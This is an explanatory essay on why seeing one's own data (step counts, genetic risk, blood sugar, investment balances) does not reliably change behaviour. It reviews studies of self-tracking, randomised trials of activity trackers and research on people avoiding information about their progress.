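# Why awareness of one's own data does not reliably change behaviour

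## What it means to be aware of one's own data, and why it is expected to change behaviour

Personal data are recorded facts about a person's behaviour, body or circumstances that the person can see, such as steps, hours of sleep, blood sugar, spending, electricity use or an inherited risk of disease. Doctors, insurers, energy companies and the makers of phones and watches supply these data, often in the hope that people who see them will behave better. In January, a hypothetical office worker's wristband shows about 5,000 steps a day. She knows this figure and knows that the app suggests 10,000, and if asked, she would say she ought to walk more. In June the wristband still shows 5,000. Both her unchanged behaviour and the expectation that it would change need explaining.

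### Having data and being aware of them

The office worker has data as soon as the wristband stores a step count, and she notices the data when she looks at the screen. To understand the number, she has to know what the device counts as a step and whether 5,000 is low for someone like her. She may also understand the number but not believe it, perhaps because she takes the wristband off at her desk.

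The psychologist William McGuire drew up a similar list in 1968 for messages of any kind. He argued that a message changes behaviour only if people receive it, pay attention to it, understand it, "yield" to it (believe it) and keep the new belief. Kersten-van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues (2017) apply his list to self-tracking in *Personal Informatics, Self-Insight, and Behavior Change*. They single out belief as a step that is likely to fail, because people tend to look for and accept evidence that fits what they already think of themselves. Being aware of one's data therefore means having noticed, understood and believed them, and still having them in mind when they matter.

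An insight goes beyond awareness. Researchers who study data displays treat it as a unit of knowledge that someone extracts from data. "5,000 steps" is a reading, whereas "I walk half as far on the days I drive to work" is an insight. It is also actionable, because it suggests something the office worker could do. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues describe a person who usually eats right before bed but sometimes eats earlier, and whose records show better sleep after the early meals. Someone who always eats late has no early meals to compare, so recording will not produce this insight until they vary when they eat.

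People can also feel that they have gained an insight when they have not. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that numbers offer more clarity than understanding, and that the pleasant feeling of having understood can stop people from asking further questions. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) applies his argument to trackers. She distinguishes self-knowledge (facts about oneself) from self-understanding (the interpretation of those facts), and points out that step counts have come to stand for fitness partly because devices can count steps. The argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that rely only on users' own reports of whether they learned something.

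Self-monitoring and feedback overlap in practice. Self-monitoring means keeping track of one's own behaviour or its results, by hand or with a device, as in a food diary. Feedback is information a person receives about how they have been doing, such as a letter from the electricity company comparing this winter's use with last winter's. The household need not have monitored anything to receive it. A fitness wristband combines the two, because the wearer chooses to keep a record but the device does the counting and reports the total.

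Clinicians used self-monitoring for decades before wearable sensors existed. *Reflecting Upon the Unintended Consequences of Personal Informatics Systems*, a review of 172 research articles by Luo, Gui and colleagues, explains that self-monitoring served both to assess patients and to treat them, because consistently monitoring a behaviour can alter it. Psychologists call this a reactive effect, and it does not have to involve insight. People may behave better because they feel observed, even by themselves, because writing something down interrupts a habit, or because they compare what they did with a standard and correct the difference (the mechanism at the centre of control theory). In *Personal Tracking as Lived Informatics*, Rooksby, Rost and colleagues (2014) interviewed a man who had bought a wristband to find out why he woke up tired. As far as they could tell, tracking alone had helped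 him sleep better.

So even when a device changes behaviour, the usual explanation of why may be wrong. If the change comes from interrupting habit, then the effort of recording is part of the treatment, and automatic sensors remove that effort.

### Where the expectation comes from

Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, former editors at *Wired* magazine, founded the Quantified Self in 2007. Today it brings together people from different countries who use or build self-tracking tools, under the motto "self-knowledge through numbers". It began as a blog whose few readers each measured something different. The founders found these readers so interesting that they held a meeting at Kelly's studio in California, where people could present what they were doing. Wolf wrote for Quantified Self (2011) that thirty people came, while Kelly remembers "20 or so" in The Technium's *Data-Driven Lives*.

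In the same piece, Kelly quotes Wolf's reasoning for the movement from a 2010 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*. Wolf argues that our memory is poor, our judgement is biased, our attention is narrow, and we have no pedometer in our feet. He calls it "a guess" that many human problems come from lacking the instruments to understand ourselves. He is more confident elsewhere in the essay, where he writes, "Once you know the facts, you can live by them", a .passage preserved in The Floating Library's *Self-Tracking is the Future* (2010).

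Enthusiasts held the idea in weaker and stronger forms. *Boing Boing's David Pescovitz on better living through extensive self-measurement* quotes Kelly as saying, "Unless something can be measured, it cannot be improved." On this view, measurement is necessary for improvement but may not be enough. A help-desk worker who tracked his migraines, salary and panic attacks went much further at a New York meetup recorded by the radio programme On the Media. He said that data become knowledge once organised, and that knowledge "makes self-improvement inevitable". Wolf was more cautious on the same programme, saying that self-trackers discover how hard it is to change one thing in isolation. When he tried to increase his own exercise sharply, his charts showed a short burst of activity and then none for weeks.

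*A Stage-Based Model of Personal Informatics Systems* (Li, Dey and Forlizzi, 2010) sets out how collecting data about oneself is expected to lead to action. Based on a survey of 68 people who collected such data, it divides the process into five stages. In preparation, people decide what to record and with which tool; in collection, they record it; in integration, they combine and transform the records into something they can look at; in reflection, they look at it and think about it; and in action, they choose what to do with their new understanding. Trouble at one stage damages the later ones, a property the paper calls cascading. One respondent recorded his data so irregularly that he had nothing worth reflecting on. Another spent so long trying out different charts that he never considered what he might change. The respondents were keen users, recruited partly through the Quantified Self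 blog, so ordinary users probably have more difficulty.

Rooksby and colleagues thought the sequence too tidy. They argued that people do not wait to act until they have collected, combined and analysed their figures, and that designers should not expect them to behave as "rational data scientists". They interviewed 22 people in a Scottish city and found several styles of tracking. Some people pursued a goal. One woman who saw 7,000 steps on her pedometer in the evening would walk another 2,000. Others only wanted a record. A nurse and her colleagues compared step counts at break time until they lost interest, because the number was the same every day. A few were looking for the cause of a problem, some were collecting points or prizes, and some mainly liked the gadget. The researchers called this "lived informatics", meaning that people use and make sense of the information as part of daily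 life, mostly on the day they produce it.

Epstein, Ping and colleagues (2015) turned that observation into a revised model in *A Lived Informatics Model of Personal Informatics*. In this model, people decide to track, select a tool, and then track and act at the same time; they lapse, and some of them resume. In the paper's surveys, about 82% of people tracking physical activity and 73% of those tracking their finances aimed to change their behaviour, while most location trackers wanted a record or some social benefit.

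Someone who counts steps out of curiosity and walks no further has not failed, and is not evidence against self-tracking. But most people who track exercise or money do hope to change, so it is fair to ask whether the data help them. Rudberg Selin, Unéus and Knudsen (2026) note in *Chasing Shadows* that writers on self-tracking still often present it as a route to self-insight. As researchers with autism or ADHD, they report that this is rarely their own experience, although they have the technical skills to analyse data.

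### The expectation as an argument

Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues named this expectation the self-improvement hypothesis, which holds that tracking oneself produces insight and that the insight then changes behaviour. They also noted that nobody had systematically assessed the evidence for it. Two links are too few to show where the process fails, because "insight" covers everything from reading a number to caring about it, and "changes" covers everything from deciding to act to starting to act. Dividing the argument into five links makes it easier to test.

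1. The person takes in the data. The office worker breaks this link if she never opens the app, misreads the chart, distrusts the count or forgets it.
2. She has reason to act differently. She may understand the figure and find that it has no bearing on anything she wants. One of the walkers whom Li and colleagues surveyed found step counts useless for this reason: "What else do I really want to know?"
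3. She decides accordingly. She may have good reason to walk more and still decide against it, because she relies on a heuristic, a simple rule that uses only part of the information ("I was busy today, so I must have moved enough"), or because of present bias, which gives extra weight to the comfort of this particular evening.
4. She carries the decision out, so far as that depends on her. Here the failure is the intention-behaviour gap: she means to walk after dinner, and habit takes her to the sofa.
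5. Her circumstances permit it. A second job, a bad knee or a road without a pavement would each be a constraint, a limit that makes the walk impossible or too costly.

Circumstances are a condition of acting, not a later step, but they are a separate link because they need a different remedy. Stronger resolve cannot fix a missing pavement, for example. Similarly, a clearer chart can correct misreading but very little else on the list.

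Suppose that each link holds for 80% of people, counting at each point only those for whom all the earlier links have held. The share for whom the whole chain holds is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. The 80% is an illustration and nobody measured it. What matters is how quickly fairly good odds multiply into poor ones. For the whole chain to hold in 80% of cases, each link would have to hold in about 96%. A perfect display, which made sure that everyone took in their data, would raise the total only from 33% to 41%.

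There is a rough empirical figure for the last two links, follow-through and circumstances. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues cite a 2002 review by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, according to which people who intend to do something have about a 47% chance of doing it. This figure covers both links because it measures only whether people acted. Replacing the two links with 47%, and leaving the other three at 80%, lowers the total to about 24%.

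This arithmetic covers a single attempt, but a tracker produces a new figure every day, so the office worker gets many chances. If three chances were independent, each with a 33% probability of success, she would have a 70% probability of succeeding at least once. The true probability is probably lower, because the same obstacles, such as her bad knee and the sofa, are there every day. Walking more also requires repeated action, so one successful evening is not yet a changed habit. On the other hand, the calculation may understate a tracker's effect because it leaves out reactive effects, which can change behaviour without going through the five links. The product therefore does not predict what a trial will find.

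### Three claims, and how to test them

"Data alone" means showing people their data without goals, advice, coaching, prompts or payment. Commercial products seldom do this. The office worker's app, for example, also suggests a target of 10,000 steps, which Rooksby and colleagues trace to what seems to have been a Japanese marketing campaign.

The thesis is that data alone do not reliably change behaviour, where "reliably" means for most of the people who receive the data, by an amount that matters, and for longer than the first few weeks. Good trials that found such changes across steps, spending and energy use would refute it. It would be rash to claim that data alone never change behaviour or that feedback is useless. Some people surely do see a figure, are shocked and act on it. Feedback also often comes with goals or advice, and a large 1996 review by the psychologists Avraham Kluger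 and Angelo DeNisi found that most feedback interventions worked, although about a third did harm.

Interviews cannot settle whether trackers change behaviour. None of the people Rooksby and colleagues interviewed had acquired a tracker and then decided to lose weight or take up running because of it. They already had the aim and used the tracker to support it. Anyone who simply compared tracker owners with non-owners would therefore mistake the effects of motivation for effects of the device.

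A randomised trial randomly assigns people to receive their data or not, so that motivated people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The behaviour of the control group, which does not receive the data, indicates what would have happened without it. A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones, but it cannot correct the flaws of badly run trials.

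Because trials measure different things, researchers often convert their results to a standardised effect, written d or SMD. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If people's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500 and the group with trackers averages 500 steps more than the control group, d is 0.2. That difference could arise because everyone with a tracker walked 500 more steps, or because one in five walked 2,500 more and the rest, like the office worker, carried on as before.

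## What happens when people are given their data and nothing else

To test the self-improvement hypothesis against published evidence, Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues looked for studies in which people received their data and nothing more, and found few. They searched four databases in January 2016, found 6,568 records and applied five criteria. A study had to report original, peer-reviewed research, and it had to concern a technology that collected data from people's daily lives and showed it to them so that they could learn from it and change. The technology could not come with coaching, advice or social comparison, and its users had to be members of the general public, not patients. The researchers also had to have checked whether users gained any insight. Only 24 studies met all five criteria. Another 31 met the first four, but nobody had checked for insight, and many of their designers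 had tested only whether the software worked or whether people liked it.

Twenty-one of these studies reported insights, most of them simple. In 15 studies, people became more aware of whatever they were tracking, such as how much they walked or how large their portions were. In six, some users worked out how one thing affected another. One man concluded from his records that coffee and driving set off his panic attacks, and after he gave up coffee he had fewer and milder ones. Nine studies reported changes in behaviour, though in several the only evidence was participants' own accounts. Six studies, a quarter of the total, reported both an insight and a change, so only these bear on both halves of the hypothesis.

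Two of the five studies that measured behaviour objectively found clearly positive results. Hori and colleagues (2013) gave nine business workers a system that counted their smiles, and they smiled more during the one-day study. Consolvo and colleagues (2008) followed 28 people for 12 weeks. Those whose phones displayed their physical activity kept it up over the holidays, while a control group did not. The other results were weak. Fujinami (2010) built a display into a mirror to show people how much they had walked, and only one of six participants walked significantly more. Collins, Cox and colleagues (2014) tested a productivity tool and found better time management in one of three experiments, then no effect in a similar study.

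Even the 12-week result does not quite show the effect of data alone, because at least one participant also had a goal. That participant said the display let them see how much more they needed to do to reach it. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues add that neither of the positive studies established whether insight had caused the change.

The reviewers had other reservations too. The studies averaged 25 participants, and one had a single participant, the researcher. Eighteen relied on interviews. When researchers supplied the systems, people typically used them for about five weeks. Seven studies followed people who already tracked themselves by choice, some recruited through Quantified Self forums. Researchers asked directly about insight in only 10 studies, while in 11 the participants seem to have raised it themselves. People are more likely to mention something they learned than to volunteer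 that they learned nothing. Only four studies reported how many participants had gained a usable insight or changed. The reviewers concluded that some people do have such experiences, but that nobody could yet say whether they are common.

Most of these flaws make tracking look better than it is. Small samples can also hide a real effect, so the weak results are not strong evidence against the hypothesis either. Later reviews have covered more studies but have not looked only at tracking without other techniques. Yfantidou, Sermpezis and Vakali (2021), for example, reviewed 129 papers on self-tracking technology and physical activity. They too found little evidence that the technology works, and no standard way of evaluating it.

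### Inherited disease risk

Randomised trials avoid the problem of self-selected users, and researchers have run a fair number of them on genetic risk. The data in these trials are a single fact, for example that someone's genes raise their risk of lung cancer or type 2 diabetes. Participants don't have to wear a device or keep a diary.

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) sets out three predictions from earlier writing. DNA results might motivate people more than other risk information because the results are so personal. They might discourage people, who tend to see genetic diseases as beyond their control. Or they might have very little effect, since other research had found that beliefs about risk have at most a small influence on behaviour.

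The review combined 18 trials in which some adults received a DNA-based estimate of their risk for a disease they could make less likely by changing their behaviour. The comparison groups received either no risk estimate or one from other sources, such as family history. Where a trial had several groups, the reviewers chose the pair that best isolated the effect of the DNA result. The main findings appear below. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, such as quitting smoking, in the two groups, and 1 means no difference. For a standardised effect (SMD), 0 means no difference. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how large or small the true effect could be.

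| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect of receiving a DNA-based risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| Diet | 7 | 1,784 | SMD 0.12 (just below 0 to 0.24) |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | SMD −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.08) |
| Alcohol use | 3 | 239 | SMD 0.07 (−0.20 to 0.35) |
| Medication use | 1 | 162 | odds ratio 1.26 (0.58 to 2.72) |
| Sun protection | 1 | 73 | SMD 0.43 (−0.03 to 0.90) |

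None of these effects is statistically significant, but some of the results are stronger evidence against a benefit than others. For physical activity, the interval is narrow, with an upper limit of 0.08, so if the trials are sound, even a small benefit is unlikely. For diet, a small benefit remains possible. For smoking, the interval runs from a 37% fall in the odds of quitting to a 35% rise, so either harm or benefit remains possible. The sun-protection trial had only 73 participants, so it could have missed a medium-sized effect.

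An average could also hide opposite reactions, if bad news prompted some people to change and good news made others complacent. Hollands and colleagues therefore compared people who learned that they carried a risky variant with those who learned that they did not. They found no clear difference in smoking, diet or alcohol use. The exception was a trial on Alzheimer's disease, in which people who learned that they carried the risky variant were more likely to report taking medication to reduce their risk (odds ratio 2.61). That may be a real effect, perhaps because taking a pill is easier than changing one's diet, but chance could easily produce one positive result among several such comparisons.

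Hollands and colleagues rated the evidence as typically low-quality and most of the trials as having a high or unclear risk of bias. Nearly all the measures of smoking, diet and activity were self-reported. People who have just heard that they are at risk know which answer the researchers hope for, so self-reports would more likely exaggerate an effect than conceal one. The trials also did not support the fear that genetic results would make people anxious or depressed.

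Laboratories can now combine many gene variants, each with a small effect, into a polygenic score. In the INFORM trial, Silarova and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of information on 956 British blood donors in four groups. The first group received nothing, and the second received lifestyle advice online. The third also received an estimate of their risk of coronary heart disease based on ordinary measures such as blood pressure, and the fourth received all this and a genetic estimate. After 12 weeks, wrist-worn sensors showed no difference in physical activity between the groups. The trial measured movement directly, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the earlier evidence, but 12 weeks is short and heart disease is only one condition.

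A genetic risk, unlike a step count, stays the same however well a person behaves, so people cannot use it to see whether they are making progress. This limits what these trials can show about trackers. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues thought insight into progress towards a goal was the most promising kind, because people who saw that they were falling short often acted at once.

### Blood sugar

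People with diabetes can prick a finger and test a drop of blood to see their blood sugar level, which depends partly on recent meals and exercise. Those who inject insulin may use the reading to choose their next dose. Many people with type 2 diabetes do not take insulin, and for them the case for daily testing has rested largely on the hope that high readings will lead them to eat or exercise differently.

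Young and colleagues (2017) examined that hope in the MONITOR trial, reported in *Glucose Self-monitoring in Non-Insulin-Treated Patients With Type 2 Diabetes in Primary Care Settings*. They randomly assigned 450 patients at 15 practices in North Carolina to one of three groups for a year. One group did not test at home. Another tested once a day and saw the reading on the meter. The third did the same, but after each reading the meter also showed an automatic message tailored to the result, meant to inform and encourage them.

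The researchers compared the groups' HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. After a year, patients who tested and saw only their readings had an average HbA1c 0.05 percentage points lower than patients who did not test (confidence interval 0.27 lower to 0.17 higher). For patients who also received messages, the difference was 0.09 points (0.31 lower to 0.14 higher). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the groups did not differ in health-related quality of life.

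The comparison between testing without messages and not testing comes close to a trial of data alone. It ran for a year in ordinary practices, with patients who had an obvious reason to care about their blood sugar. Because it measured HbA1c, it could detect an improvement whether patients changed their diet, took their tablets more regularly or persuaded their doctors to adjust a prescription. But HbA1c is a result of behaviour, so the trial cannot show at which step the data failed to help. It also leaves open what effect continuous glucose sensors have, because a sensor can show the rise in blood sugar after a particular breakfast within the hour, while a person who tests once a day may never see it.

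### Activity trackers

The best evidence that data alone reliably change behaviour comes from trials of trackers, in which people who receive one walk more, on average, than people who do not.

Ferguson and colleagues (2022) carried out an umbrella review, combining 39 existing reviews with nearly 164,000 participants. They found standardised effects on physical activity of 0.3 to 0.6, according to Malaikah's *From data to action* (2026). *Deconstructing Fitbit to Specify the Effective Features in Promoting Physical Activity* (Takano, Oba and colleagues, 2024) cites meta-analyses that translate effects of this size into roughly 1,800 extra steps a day, which would take the office worker from 5,000 steps to 6,800. If trackers helped everyone equally, and activity followed a bell curve, about 62% of tracker wearers would be more active than the average person without one at an effect of 0.3,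 and about 73% at 0.6, compared with 50% if trackers had no effect. Malaikah also summarises a 2024 umbrella review by Longhini and colleagues, which drew on 302 separate trials. They had moderate confidence that trackers increase steps in middle-aged adults, but found little good evidence that the increase lasts.

The newest reviews agree that activity trackers tend to increase physical activity. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* (Hamdani, Saragiotto and colleagues, 2026) combined trials in people aged 60 or over with a health condition such as diabetes, lung disease or a past stroke. Around the end of the programmes, people with trackers took 1,671 more steps a day than people who received little or no help. The reviewers called this estimate very uncertain, largely because the trials' results varied so much. They had more confidence in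 the result at about 12 months, when six trials gave an average advantage of 1,838 steps a day. The lower end of the confidence interval, 980 steps, was still above the 775 that they regarded as enough to matter. The effect was uncertain at six and 24 months.

*Physical activity interventions for older adults*, an overview of reviews from January 2026, lists several more positive averages, including one of about 1,300 extra steps a day. In *Efficacy of activity tracker-based interventions and their behavioral components*, Estorff, Ebert and colleagues (2026) found benefits in most of 18 trials with older adults, mainly over the first six months. Trackers had less effect on sitting time, and no trial that measured it with a device found an improvement. In *Technology-Based Interventions for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behaviour in Adults*, Guerriero, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) also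 found that steps rose more consistently than sitting time fell.

A large body of evidence suggests that trackers work. The effects on step counts are large enough, and at 12 months apparently durable enough, to meet two of the three conditions for a reliable change. It is less clear whether most wearers benefit. Guerriero and colleagues mention one analysis of long-term users in which only about 17% responded with an immediate peak in activity.

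The best-known negative result comes from IDEA, a weight-loss trial that Jakicic and colleagues ran with 471 adults aged 18 to 35, almost all of them overweight or obese. The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016) describes the procedure. For six months everyone followed a low-calorie diet, was told to exercise more and attended group counselling. Everyone then also had telephone counselling, text-message prompts and online study materials. At the same point, one group began recording its diet and activity on a website, while the other received a wearable device and a web page displaying its data. After two years the website group had lost 5.9 kg and the device group 3.5 kg, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

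The IDEA trial compared two ways of keeping a record, since both groups monitored themselves and both had counselling. The University of Pittsburgh's *Activity Trackers Are Ineffective at Sustaining Weight Loss* (2016) makes it sound like a test of data against no data by describing a comparison between people with wearables and people who had only counselling. The result is evidence against the assumption that a device which automates the recording must improve a weight-loss programme, and it fits the idea that the effort of recording is part of the treatment. The trial did not test that explanation, though, and the groups did not differ significantly in diet or activity, so the cause of the difference in weight is unknown. The device was also an armband from the early 2010s, and about a quarter of the participants did not complete the study.

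### What the tracker trials compare

Many trials, like IDEA, mix data with other help. The tracker was the main treatment in only 14 of the 44 trials that Hamdani and colleagues found, and was part of a larger programme in the rest. If people who receive a pedometer, an exercise plan and a weekly telephone call walk more than people who receive a leaflet, the trial shows that the package works, but not what the pedometer contributed.

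Estorff and colleagues tried to get closer to the effect of the tracker itself by excluding trials built around personal coaching or group sessions. Most of the 18 trials they kept still combined the tracker with several other techniques, most often a goal. In a trial by Rowley and colleagues (2019), for example, the simpler of two programmes consisted of a pedometer and a target of 10,000 steps. *From One-Size-Fits-All to Data-Driven Recovery*, a review of wearables after hip and knee replacement, describes a trial in which patients who could see their steps and had daily goals walked more than patients who wore the same device without feedback. Because the first group saw their step counts and also had goals, nobody can tell which made the difference.

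Removing the extra programme would still not leave people with only their data, because manufacturers build other techniques into the devices. Malaikah reports two studies in which researchers checked trackers against a standard list of 93 behaviour change techniques, such as setting goals, giving rewards and prompting people to act. Lyons and colleagues (2014) found an average of 23 techniques per device in 13 activity monitors, and Düking and colleagues (2020) found an average of 19 per device in five wrist-worn devices.

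*Benefits of wearable-based cardiac rehabilitation interventions in secondary prevention*, a 2025 meta-analysis of heart patients, is probably the best evidence that a tracker can raise step counts with little extra help. Across 11 trials, patients with wearables took about 1,060 more steps a day than those without. The gain was about 1,850 steps in trials that added nothing to the wearable and about 570 in trials that added other components. However, the trials with added components may have had different patients or better-treated control groups. Sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under different assumptions, also cast doubt on the difference between the two kinds of trial. Even without added components, a wearable has built-in goals and reminders. Other reviews have found larger effects when trackers come with counselling and goals.

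Takano and colleagues removed more of a tracker's features than most researchers have. They recruited 70 adults in Japan who did not exercise regularly and gave each of them a Fitbit smartwatch for four weeks. For one group, the researchers turned off step goals, social features and nearly all notifications. The watches still displayed steps, sleep and heart rate, and the one prompt was a message at nine each evening asking participants to read their step count and type it into an online form. The participants wore the watches almost constantly, so they saw their data. This group's self-reported physical activity did not change significantly, and neither did that of the two groups who were given goals or other people's step counts.

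More than half of the participants who began the study with no intention of exercising moved to a later stage of readiness. This would fit the idea that data change people's intentions before their behaviour. But every group had a tracker, so joining a study about exercise might have been enough to cause the change. Each group also had only 23 or 24 members, enough to detect a standardised effect of about 0.87 but not the modest effects that trackers usually have.

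### A trial that would isolate the data

Researchers can isolate the effect of seeing one's data by giving everyone the same device and hiding the number from some of them. *Feasibility of Using Mobile Technology to Improve Physical Activity*, a study of people with diabetes in Asia, compared three groups. One wore a Garmin wristband that showed their steps, another wore the same wristband with the screen covered in black ink, and a control group received their usual care. Comparing the inked-over group with the control group would show whether wearing a device changes behaviour, perhaps because people feel observed. Comparing the two wristband groups would show what seeing the number adds. However, participants wore the wristbands for only two days, which is too short a time to learn much about a habit.

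In a 2023 trial, *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, participants wore an Apple Watch for a week without seeing their step counts. The researchers then showed some of them an accurate count, so the same people can be compared before and after seeing their data, although the weather, their workload or their enthusiasm for the study may also have changed. Other participants saw counts that the researchers had secretly raised or lowered by 40%, so the trial could also separate the effect of the displayed number from the effect of walking more or less.

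A proper test would use the Asian study's three groups and run for at least six months. It would recruit people who had not already decided to get fit, and it would remove targets, badges and reminders from the device. The researchers would report how many people changed and by how much, as well as the average. They would also need many more participants than most studies have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of size *d*, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

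16 ÷ *d*²

people in each group. For an effect of 0.2 that is 400 people per group, or 1,200 in all, before allowing for dropouts. The studies that Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues reviewed averaged 25.

Such a trial would still not perfectly isolate the effect of data. Someone who sees 5,000 steps on a bare display may well have heard that 10,000 is the number to aim for, and so would have a goal as well as data. Participants would also have to avoid the step counters in their phones, or the group with inked-over screens would have data too.

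## Avoiding, misreading and discounting one's own data

In the Fitbit trial by Takano and colleagues, participants read their step count every evening and typed it into a form. The office worker doesn't have to open her app, and after a week of driving to work she may prefer not to. If she does open it, she may discount her step count, sometimes with good reason.

### Not looking

*The Ostrich Problem* (Webb, Chang and Benn, 2013) describes people's tendency to avoid or reject information about their progress towards a goal, even when they consider the goal important. It cites a 2012 British survey in which only 10% of people who worried about money every day checked their finances at least once a month. People can also reject information they already have. A shopper whose card fails at the till has a strong hint about her bank balance, but may then avoid the bank so she doesn't have to hear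 the figure.

The definition of avoidance excludes people who cannot get the information or cannot make sense of it, such as shoppers who give up on a confusing nutrition label. It also excludes most people who measure the wrong thing. A student who counts the pages she has read, instead of checking whether she understood them, is avoiding information only if she chose to count pages so that she wouldn't find out. A clearer label could help the confused shopper but not someone who doesn't want to look.

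Webb and colleagues explain the problem as a conflict between four motives. Self-assessment, the desire to know accurately how one is doing, and self-improvement, the desire to do better, both give people reasons to look at their data. Self-enhancement, the desire to think well of oneself, leads people to avoid figures they expect to be bad. One person with diabetes felt that the blood sugar meter was "telling me I'm being bad" and decided not to use it that day. Self-verification, the desire for information that fits one's existing view of oneself, can lead people to reject good news too. If the office worker thinks of herself as unfit, she might attribute a 12,000-step day to a faulty sensor.

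Looking at bad figures is unpleasant but helps later, so Webb and colleagues expect people to avoid it when they are short of self-control. They do not think avoidance is always a mistake, because although monitoring generally helps people reach their goals, beginners may need encouraging news to keep going. In one set of experiments, people who were far from a goal exaggerated their progress and tried harder as a result.

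In *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?* (2017), Chang, Webb and Benn asked 288 volunteers to recall a time when they had not checked their progress. One, for example, had left credit card statements unopened. The volunteers rated 74 possible reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers sorted the reasons into ten groups. In a second study, 634 people trying to lose weight said how strongly they held similar beliefs about their own goal and how often they weighed themselves. They could then use an online calculator that would supposedly tell them whether they were on track.

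| Reason for not checking | Average agreement in the first study | What dieters did if they held this belief more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| It would change how I see myself or my situation | 4.76 | No clear difference |
| I might have to do something I don't want to do | 4.73 | Weighed themselves more often |
| My progress was poor | 4.50 | No clear difference |
| The goal made me feel bad | 4.41 | Weighed themselves less often |
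| Bad news would have discouraged me | 3.87 | No clear difference |
| I had little control over the result | 3.46 | Used the calculator more and weighed themselves more often |
| The information would not be useful | 3.33 | Used the calculator less and weighed themselves less often |
| The information would be inaccurate | 3.19 | Used the calculator less |
| Good news would have made me slacken | 3.18 | No clear difference |
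| The information was hard to get or understand | 3.16 | No clear difference |

People mostly gave emotional reasons for not checking, but these reasons predicted the dieters' behaviour poorly. Doubts about whether the information was useful predicted avoidance better. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may not know why they avoid checking and, when asked, offer whatever reason seems plausible or memorable. However, the second study was correlational, and all ten beliefs together explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people weighed themselves. It also cannot show whether the dieters who doubted the information had good reason to or were looking for an excuse.

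Trackers may make avoidance less common by presenting goals as quantities. In interviews and two online surveys, Chang, Webb and colleagues found that people checked their progress more when they thought about a goal in terms of quantities (*Which Factors Are Associated with Monitoring Goal Progress?*, 2017). They checked less when the goal was to avoid something bad, as many health goals are.

The calculator took about ten minutes to fill in, so some dieters may have declined because they had better things to do. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) use a stricter standard, counting avoidance as active only if a person knows the information is available and would turn it down even if it were free. Standard economic theory predicts almost no avoidance of this kind, because it values information only for helping people make decisions, and anyone can ignore free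 information. Golman and colleagues therefore review theories of belief-based utility, in which people also get pleasure or pain directly from what they believe.

Some people will pay to avoid information about themselves. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the type 1 herpes virus, and 16% did so for type 2, which most participants considered more serious. Most did not pay to avoid either result. Eil and Rao gave people a first hint about how others had rated their looks or how they had done on an intelligence test. People with disappointing hints were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to see it.

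### When investors check their accounts

Online investment accounts record every login, so researchers can observe avoidance without asking investors to explain it. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, describe an investor who has heard on the news how the market moved, so she can estimate the gain or loss on her own portfolio before she looks. She will learn the exact figure eventually, and chooses only whether to look now or wait.

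Looking now makes the news feel stronger, by a proportion α. If she waits, she only partly gets used to the news in the meantime, so a proportion θ of it still affects her later. For an investor who is indifferent to risk, the extra pleasure from looking now is

(α − θ) × *p*.

Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. Looking then adds 3 units to an investor's pleasure when she expects a gain of 10 and takes away 3 when she expects a loss of 10. After a fall, she will still look if the exact figure would help her make a decision worth more than 3 units. If θ is larger than α, the model predicts that investors will look more after bad news.

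Karlsson and colleagues found, as predicted, that people checked their accounts more often when the stock market was up. They compared the market each day with its average over the previous four days. When it was 1% higher, people checked Swedish state pension accounts about 1% more often (2002 to 2004) and logged in to accounts at the American fund company Vanguard about 5% more often (2006 to 2008).

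In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues followed individual Vanguard accounts over 2007 and 2008 and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors who held only bonds logged in more when shares were falling. This supports the emotional explanation, because a fall in share prices is not bad news for someone who owns no shares. People who avoided looking in 2007 tended to avoid it again in 2008.

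A British study, *The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014), did not replicate the effect. Over six years, 617 Barclays clients logged in more after both gains and losses, even at weekends, when they could not trade. Gherzi and colleagues likened this vigilance to that of meerkats. Sicherman and colleagues replied that the sample was small and made up of survey respondents, and that investors may log in to look for opportunities even if they end up not trading. The Barclays clients were also active traders, who have more use for bad news, while most of the Vanguard accounts were retirement savings.

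*Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2024) looked at the shares each Barclays investor had just bought rather than the market as a whole. Investors logged in more when a new purchase had gained value. Those who logged in on a Saturday were more likely to log in again on Sunday if their share had risen on Friday, although share prices don't change over the weekend. The researchers then told other investors how one of their shares had done and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. People whose share had gained were about 21% more likely to accept. In a second experiment, doubling the payment made less difference to acceptance than whether the share had gained or lost.

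These investors already knew the result, so they were avoiding the experience of looking at it. The office worker may likewise know that she has hardly walked this week and still not want to see the number. In that case she loses little information by not looking, although she may miss a reminder.

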